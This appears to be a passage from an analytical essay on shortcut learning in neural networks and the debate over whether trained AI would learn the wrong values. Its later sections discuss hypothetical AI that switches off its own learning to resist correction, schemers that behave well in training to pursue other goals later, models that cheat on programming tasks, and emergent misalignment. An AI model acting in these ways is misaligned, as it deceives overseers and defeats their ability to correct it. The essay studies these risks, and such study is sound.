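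The eight-input case shows why the set of candidate rules must be small. If the candidates are "tank", "cloud", "tank or cloud" and "tank and cloud", the learner needs two labels, one for a tank in sunshine and one for an empty field under cloud. If it keeps all sixteen rules that fit the examples, half of them accept each unseen input and half reject it, so it needs labels for all four. With real photographs and no restriction on the rules, it would need a label for every unseen photograph and would never finish. The learner therefore needs a strong inductive bias before it starts.

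The guarantee also requires the right rule to be among the learner's hypotheses. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk by Taylor for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this unrealistic because the world is too complicated to be one of those hypotheses. Taylor was working on a weaker condition, in which the learner's initial probabilities may be wrong but must give every rule at least a fixed fraction of its true probability. Early results were promising for some kinds of learning but incomplete.

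A learner might also ask useless questions. *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, a page from Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes a hypothetical tank detector that classifies images by brightness and tries to find the exact threshold. It shows its user random patterns of pixels at intermediate light levels. The user, who doesn't know what is going on, labels them all "not tanks". The detector learns a very precise brightness rule without ever asking about a tank. A learner needs to ask questions that distinguish between plausible concepts, not just questions about borderline cases of one concept. A commenter on the page replies that a moderately capable reasoner could predict what people would say about such cases, so the remaining problem is getting it to use that knowledge. That reply looks stronger now that language models can describe the competing concepts in words.

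### Training rules to disagree

Two methods from 2022 put part of this proposal into practice. Both require unlabelled pictures in which the coincidence no longer holds.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, use one network with several final layers, or heads. Every head has to fit the training labels. On the unlabelled pictures, training makes the heads' answers as statistically independent as possible, so that one head's answer is little help in predicting another's. Rewarding disagreement alone could produce one head that follows the background and another that gives the opposite answer on the unlabelled pictures, and both would be using the same feature. A person then labels the pictures on which the heads differ most, and the designers keep the head that gets the most right.

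For the hardest test, the team removed all the minority examples from the Waterbirds training set. Their method, DivDis, reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst group using 16 labels. Two networks trained separately in the ordinary way reached 34.8% as an ensemble, and 36.0% when the team used labels to pick the better one. Retraining with a different random seed had not produced a good alternative. The network could learn the other rule, but training found it only when a term in the loss encouraged it.

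DivDis did better with four labels than last-layer retraining did with 128, though DivDis also used the unlabelled pictures. On the digits paired with cars and trucks, a single label was enough to choose the right head. On the ordinary hair-colour task, DivDis had only 55.0% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 81.1% for Just Train Twice when tuned with group labels.

*Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) describes D-BAT, a method that trains two networks in turn. The first trains normally, and the second has to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on unlabelled pictures. When the colours of handwritten digits always matched their labels in training but were random in testing, accuracy was 12.3% after ordinary training and 90.2% for the better of the two networks. For detecting cancer in tissue images from a new hospital, D-BAT raised accuracy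 from 80.3% to 93.1% with unlabelled images from that hospital, and to 88.8% with unlabelled images from a different one. It made hardly any difference on photographs of household and office objects.

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) reports that which method is better depends on the unlabelled data. The tank detector example may explain why. If the new photographs are all minority examples, the rules "tank" and "cloud" disagree on every one, which is what D-BAT rewards. If tanks and clouds are unrelated in the new photographs, the two rules give independent answers, as DivDis requires, and agree half the time. D-BAT would then push the second network away from "tank" on the photographs where the two rules agree.

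Pagliardini and colleagues also warn that if the unlabelled pictures look different from the training pictures, the second network can learn to tell the two sets apart. It can then match the first network's answers on the training pictures and contradict them on the others, without learning anything about tanks.

### Concepts and prompts in language models

In emergent misalignment, a fine-tuned language model learns a broad harmful rule instead of a narrow one. Two remedies from 2025 are meant to block the broad rule without changing the training answers.

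In *concept ablation fine-tuning*, Casademunt and colleagues find directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to an unwanted concept, and remove the activity along those directions throughout fine-tuning. Gradient descent then has to fit the examples without relying on that concept. In the emergent misalignment experiments, the method cut misaligned answers about tenfold without making the model worse at the training task. It needs no new examples, but someone has to look at the directions and decide which ones are unwanted.

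*Inoculation prompting*, which two teams described in 2025, changes only the prompt. The designers add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted trait, then leave it out when they use the model. Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. When the training examples included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed. The likely reason is that the instruction already makes Spanish answers probable, so the loss puts little pressure on the model to learn to answer in Spanish without it. A cue that already explains the labels reduces the pressure to learn a core feature in the same way, but here the effect helps the designers.

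Researchers at Anthropic reported a similar result in November 2025 for models that learned to cheat on programming tasks. Telling a model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced its misbehaviour in other situations by 75–90%, although it still cheated on almost every task. Inoculation therefore limits how far a trait spreads, but designers still have to correct the reward to stop the trait itself. They also have to know what the trait is, because the instruction must name it.

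### Larger and more varied pretraining

Designers can also leave the training procedure alone and start from a better network. Kamath and colleagues cite a comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz in which ordinary training, with up-to-date networks and data augmentation, performed as well as methods designed for new environments. CLIP's results on unusual scenes also suggest that a better network can help.

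Kirichenko and colleagues' Waterbirds networks all started from ImageNet weights, which gave them good bird features. Even so, the network trained without minority examples scored 38.4%. Pretraining had made the intended rule easy to learn, but the background predicted the training labels equally well. The mixed results for larger language models on the "always A" questions are consistent with this. Pretraining probably helps most when the new training set contains at least a few exceptions, since a network that already recognises birds can learn from those exceptions instead of memorising them.

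### What the labels leave out

Suppose a weather service had borrowed the army's photographs to train a cloud detector. Every tank picture was cloudy and every other picture sunny, so the two training sets would have been identical. A method that used only those photographs and labels would have produced the same detector for both, and it would have been wrong for one of them. Any remedy that works for both must therefore use additional information.

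| Remedy | Further information it uses |
|---|---|
| Adding or balancing examples | knowledge of the cue, and labelled examples that break it |
| Randomised collection | control over how people gather the data |
| Group DRO | a group label for every training example |
| Just Train Twice | group labels for a small validation set |
| New last layer | a small set of examples with balanced groups |
| Invariant risk minimisation | the environment each example came from, or a substitute for it |
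| KWIK learning | a short list of candidate rules that includes the right one, and a person's answers |
| DivDis and D-BAT | unlabelled examples that break the coincidence, and some labels to choose between the rules |
| Concept ablation | a judgement about which internal concepts are unwanted |
| Inoculation prompting | a description of the unwanted trait |
| Larger pretraining | other data, in which the coincidence is weaker or absent |

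The amount of labelling needed can be very small. A single label, for example, settled the choice between digits and vehicles. But that label was useful only because the team already had pictures in which the digits and vehicles no longer matched, and because the person labelling knew which of the two was supposed to determine the label.

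## The argument that an AI would learn the wrong values

Nobody has trained a superhuman AI on examples of good and bad outcomes, so any claim about the values it would learn is an extrapolation. Yudkowsky told the tank story to support one such claim, during a dispute with the computer scientist Bill Hibbard about how to make an AI care about people.

### Hibbard's proposal and the smiley faces

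In 2001, Hibbard proposed that relatively simple machines first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then "hard-wire the result of this learning" into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values, so that human happiness reinforced their behaviour and unhappiness discouraged it. The recogniser would have been a kind of reward model that stayed fixed after training.

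In a draft book chapter, Yudkowsky objected that the recogniser might put a tiny picture of a smiley face into "the same attractor" as a real smile, meaning it would give the same answer for both. A powerful enough AI might then fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces, which take far less material than happy people.

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called these assumptions contradictory because the AI would be intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet unable to distinguish a tiny smiley face from a human face. He wrote that even a simple neural network can learn that difference, and that he had never committed himself to a particular kind of network.

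Yudkowsky accepted that the AI could tell a human smile from a molecular smiley face but denied that this solves the problem. Two different photographs are different strings of ones and zeros, so a program can distinguish them by checking whether they are equal. It needs a rule to decide which one counts as a smile, and nothing in a picture marks it as a positive example. If the training set has three smiles as positive examples, and frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative ones, then classing a molecular smiley face with the smiles fits the training labels as well as classing it with the cats. The right answer also depends on the purpose. Someone sorting artworks would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, even though she is a painting.

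Hibbard (2006) gave a better reply in their mailing-list exchange, *Re: Two draft papers*. He agreed that the AI has to classify things as people do, and argued that people mostly share the same classifications, which is how they understand each other. An AI rewarded for agreeing with them would learn the consensus, which is that a molecular smiley face isn't a human being. By then he had also given up hard-wired recognition and wanted the AI to keep learning as people changed, for example if they took on other physical forms.

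Continued feedback could supply the labels that the original training set lacked. People could correct the AI after it made its first molecular smiley face, much as one picture of a tank in sunshine would have excluded "cloud". This would work only if people noticed the mistake before it did much harm and the AI kept accepting corrections. Yudkowsky replied to the revised proposal that the AI could mass-produce things that resemble programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" Recognising agreement is also a classification task, and its examples can fit more than one concept.

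Yudkowsky also described two problems that don't involve shortcuts. In one, a recogniser could match Hibbard's own judgement on every possible face, and an AI motivated to produce the smiles it recognises could still fix people's faces in a permanent smile. The classifier would have learned the intended concept, but its designers would have been wrong to choose smiles as the goal.

The other problem is that some moral questions arise only after the examples have been labelled. Terri Schiavo was an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support became the subject of a long dispute. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece couldn't teach an AI whether switching off her life support was murder, because the people labelling them would never have had to consider life support.

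### From faces to outcomes

In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) considers a more general design. The AI uses a model of the world to predict the outcome of each available action, then takes the action whose outcome it rates highest. It learns to rate outcomes from labelled examples of them.

Suppose the examples give high ratings to happy people and low ratings to people suffering pointlessly. A simple rule that fits them is that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are valuable, and the AI could satisfy it by building cheap animatronic figures. Designers might easily forget to include such a figure with a low rating. Soares notes that Hibbard acknowledged in 2012 that his own proposal had this flaw.

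The AI would build figures instead of looking after people because its rule leaves out size and moral worth. Soares describes outcomes by the number of happy-looking, human-shaped objects, their size, and their moral worth. In ordinary experience nearly all such objects are people, about two metres tall and with full moral worth, so a rating based on the number alone fits the examples. But 70 tonnes of material could make a thousand 70-kilogram bodies or 70 million one-gram figures, and an AI searching for the highest number would make the figures. If they were forbidden, the AI would still be searching for the highest number, so it would move on to the next easiest method, such as drugging people, and then to the one after that.

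An AI of this kind might also resist correction. If it rates animatronic figures highly, it can predict that more training data would lower their rating and that it would then build fewer of them. Its current ratings would therefore favor switching off its own learning. Branwen's argument that biased data is a self-limiting problem assumes that mistakes lead to retraining, but this system would have a reason to prevent retraining. Soares and a colleague had studied how to design an AI with no reason to resist correction, but nobody had a complete proposal.

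The labels also have to keep their meaning when the AI's model of the world changes. Soares imagines programmers who want an AI to produce diamond and label outcomes by counting carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. If the AI later adopts a theory of protons, neutrons and electrons, the part that looks for atoms may find none, leaving the AI indifferent between nearly all outcomes. People would immediately recognize a nucleus with six protons as a carbon atom, but the program needs a method for working that out.

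Asking people about unclear cases could help if the AI asked the right questions. Soares worries that it might spend the first week asking about wind patterns and the second asking about differences in elevation, and not ask whether brains matter until the programmers had lost interest. He suggests that an AI with a good enough model of people may already have the information to deduce that they care more about brains than about wind, though the designers would still have to make it use that information in the right way.

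### Knowing what people mean

Yudkowsky's essay compares hoping that an AI will learn "good" from examples to training a neural network on winning and losing chess games and expecting it to produce winning moves. The comparison is much weaker now, because KataGo became superhuman at Go by learning mainly from the results of games. But KataGo's trouble with circular groups shows that a network can learn "winning" extremely well and still have a gap that people easily see.

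Language models are a more direct test. In a comment on the essay, the AI researcher Alex Turner bet that a language model wouldn't count a molecular smiley face as a smile, then asked one and won. Turner concludes that the "simple little words" Yudkowsky mocked do work, and that the enormous number of possible concepts is weak evidence about what real networks learn. One question to one model is a tiny experiment, and the model's training data may well have included this example. But language models now routinely handle borderline cases like this, so Turner's result isn't surprising.

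Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky would have predicted the same answer from a model whose training rewards answers that people rate highly. That may be so, but a model has to represent the distinction somehow to give such answers reliably. Yudkowsky's essay called the real problem "one of communication", meaning that it is hard to convey the boundaries of a category like "good". Language models have considerably weakened the premise that examples can't convey such boundaries, at least where people agree. They are also available before anyone has built an AI that could control the galaxy, as Hibbard's plan required.

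Defenders of the argument say the hard part was always making the AI care about its designers' intentions. Soares wrote in 2015 that understanding those intentions wouldn't compel an AI to follow them. People know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they don't conclude that contraception is wrong.

Some small-scale experiments support this distinction. Mishra and colleagues' models sometimes worked out in writing that another option was right and still chose option A, because they had learned in training to choose by position.

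Kirichenko and colleagues' Waterbirds networks had a similar fault, and retraining only the last layer on a small balanced set repaired it. If a language model already has a good concept of human welfare, making it act on that concept might take similarly few examples. This is a reason for optimism that was missing from the debate in 2006. But the examples would have to include cases where what is good for people differs from what looks good to labellers, and labellers are most likely to get those cases wrong.

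### Ordinary faces and extreme ones

Yudkowsky has also argued that human value is fragile, in that leaving out a single component could ruin the result. An AI that valued everything people value except variety might repeat one perfect moment forever. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. Yet networks that generate pictures of faces almost never leave out the nose. People can forget a whole component when they write down their values from memory, but Grace doubts that a network trained on plenty of data would make that mistake.

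Critics, including Soares, answered that Grace was looking at typical faces. They thought the better comparison was the picture that a face classifier would score as the most face-like possible, and they expected that picture to look monstrous.

A classifier can give its highest scores to pictures that don't look like faces, even if it makes no mistakes on ordinary pictures. Suppose it uses a single measurement, such as the contrast between eyes and cheeks. Faces average 1 on this measurement and other pictures average 0, both with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 0.2. If the two kinds are equally common, the best possible score for a picture with measurement x is 25(x − 0.5), the logarithm of the odds that it is a face. An average face scores 12.5. A picture with a measurement of 3 scores 62.5, although it is ten standard deviations from the average face and no real face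 looks like that. The score measures how much likelier the picture is under one distribution than under the other, so it keeps rising with x even when the picture resembles neither kind.

A generator that had learned the same things about faces would produce pictures with measurements around 1, about 95% of them between 0.6 and 1.4. Its most probable picture would be an ordinary face with a measurement of exactly 1. So Grace's faces are good evidence that networks can learn what is typical of a complicated category, but poor evidence about what happens when another system searches for the highest score, which is how the robots trained on learned rewards went wrong.

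Whether the faces are a good guide to an AI's values therefore depends on how the AI chooses its actions. An AI that imitates what sensible people do resembles the generator, while one that searches for the plan with the highest rating resembles the search for the most face-like picture. Language models are in between. Pretraining teaches them to produce typical text, and reinforcement learning pushes them towards higher scores, often with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The penalty keeps the output ordinary, but it also discourages good plans that are unlike anything in the data.

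In AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope doubt that a search for extreme scores would produce anything cunning. They imagine a hospital that has a language model propose many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. With enough plans to choose from, the winner might tell the staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. They don't expect the winner to be a plot to hack the classifier, because such plots don't strongly express the features that separated safe plans from risky ones in the data. The spinning robot arm in Tien and colleagues' experiment is consistent with their view, since it earned a high score and achieved nothing. But KataGo's opponents found elaborate sequences of moves by searching against a flawed judge, so such a search can also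 produce something competent.

### What should one count?

Yudkowsky's count of possible concepts has a counterpart for goals, which concerns *scheming*, where an AI behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later. Belrose and Pope quote a version from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. An AI that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn a high reward. A schemer could have a very wide range of long-term goals, since any of them could give it a reason to behave well for now. There are "more" schemers in this sense, so training should produce one, other things being equal. Carlsmith prefers a looser argument, which he calls hazy. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some reason training would avoid it.

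Belrose and Pope reply with a parody, which argues that training should produce a network that only memorises its examples. There are "more" such networks, because they can do almost anything on other inputs, while a network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function. Belrose and Pope apply the parody to networks that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million such sums, and the number of functions that get all 992 examples right has about 430 million digits. The share of these functions that also get more than half of the other sums right is too small for standard high-precision software to calculate, yet the trained networks do generalise to new sums.

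Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when nothing favours one over another. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to show that "at random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the process. In the paradox, a triangle with equal sides has its corners on a circle, and someone draws a random straight line across the circle. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if they pick its two ends at random on the circle, 1/2 if they pick its distance from the centre at random, and 1/4 if they pick its midpoint at random inside the circle.

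The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger accepts that counting functions fails, and argues for counting programs, or settings of the weights, instead. A small example shows how much this can change. Suppose every program is 40 bits long:

- A memorising program uses 30 bits to store its training answers. The other 10 determine its answers to everything else, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such programs, and each computes a different function.
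- A program for the general rule uses 15 bits. The other 25 do nothing, so there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, such programs, and all of them compute the same function.

Counting functions favours memorising by 1,024 to 1, but counting programs favours the general rule by about 33,000 to 1. Hubinger's method therefore correctly predicts that networks will generalise, which the parody's method fails to do.

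Counting programs doesn't predict that neural networks will generalise as intended. If "tank" is the 15-bit rule and "cloud" takes only 10 bits, "cloud" has 32 times as many programs. The parody is about overfitting, whereas "cloud" is a shortcut that passes the photographer's held-out tests. The success of neural networks on such tests is therefore good evidence against memorisation but much weaker evidence against shortcuts.

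Hubinger also concedes that nobody understands the weights of real networks well enough to do the count effectively. Turner takes this to mean that the corrected argument can't be made. The random-sampling experiments come closest to such a count, but they didn't involve goals.

Carlsmith replies that one failed guess doesn't discredit this way of guessing. Suppose Bob went to a restaurant in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Someone who knows nothing about Bob should think it quite likely that he ate Chinese food. Learning that he also went golfing, in a town with many more cinemas than golf courses, shouldn't change that estimate much. Similarly, training's tendency to avoid memorising makes scheming less likely only if whatever steers training away from memorising also steers it away from scheming. If training avoids memorising because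 it favours simplicity, it might even favour schemers, whose goals can be very simple.

The reply is sound, but it barely narrows the probability of scheming. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* makes a similar point with biology. Of all the possible DNA sequences for a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse, very few would produce legs, but evolution produced legs anyway. A count of possibilities is weak evidence when a selection process might strongly favour one of them.

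A reader of Belrose and Pope's essay objects to the count, citing the coin experiments. Astronomically many strange rules fit a training set in which 2% of the levels have the coin in a random place, yet the agents mostly learned to go to the coin. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, answers that the count applies only to an AI that already understands its situation and can plan a deception. For such an AI, every goal is compatible with good behaviour in training, so even varied examples wouldn't rule any of them out. The coin agents are nowhere near capable of planning a deception. Under Byrnes's condition, experiments on agents this simple can neither refute nor support the argument.

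Belrose and Pope go further and deny that an AI has a true inner goal apart from its behaviour. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether a frog aims at flies or at little black dots, since it catches the same flies either way. Belrose and Pope think there need not be a definite answer, as long as the system behaves correctly in every situation it is likely to encounter. But the difference matters once some of the dots are not flies, and one can describe it purely as a difference in behaviour. They conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting an argument for scheming doesn't justify a number that low, and they offer only brief evidence against scheming itself.

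### How close is close enough?

An AI that learned human values would presumably get them slightly wrong, even if the result were nothing like the smiley faces. Grace points out that people's values differ too, and might still differ after long reflection. If an AI's values fell within the human range, a future it controlled might be no worse than one controlled by another person. People also learn many of their values from examples, so an AI's errors could be about as large as the differences between people, and more data could reduce them.

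Grace allows for an exception to the argument from human variety. An AI might understand its situation and only pretend to have the values its designers wanted. Its real values could then be almost anything, so the argument would no longer be reassuring.

It is also unclear whether small differences would have large effects. The example of the animatronic figures assumes that the AI pursues its rating as far as it can, with nothing to stop it. Grace thinks many useful systems would not go nearly that far. A program could tidy a house reliably by following many learned responses to particular situations, without looking for new ways to make the house tidier or gathering resources to do so. If hard maximisers tend to cause damage, their owners also have a commercial reason to prefer milder systems. Experiments have shown that searching for high scores exposes errors in a learned reward, but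 nobody has tested how large an error in an AI's values would have to be to cause disaster if the AI had real power.
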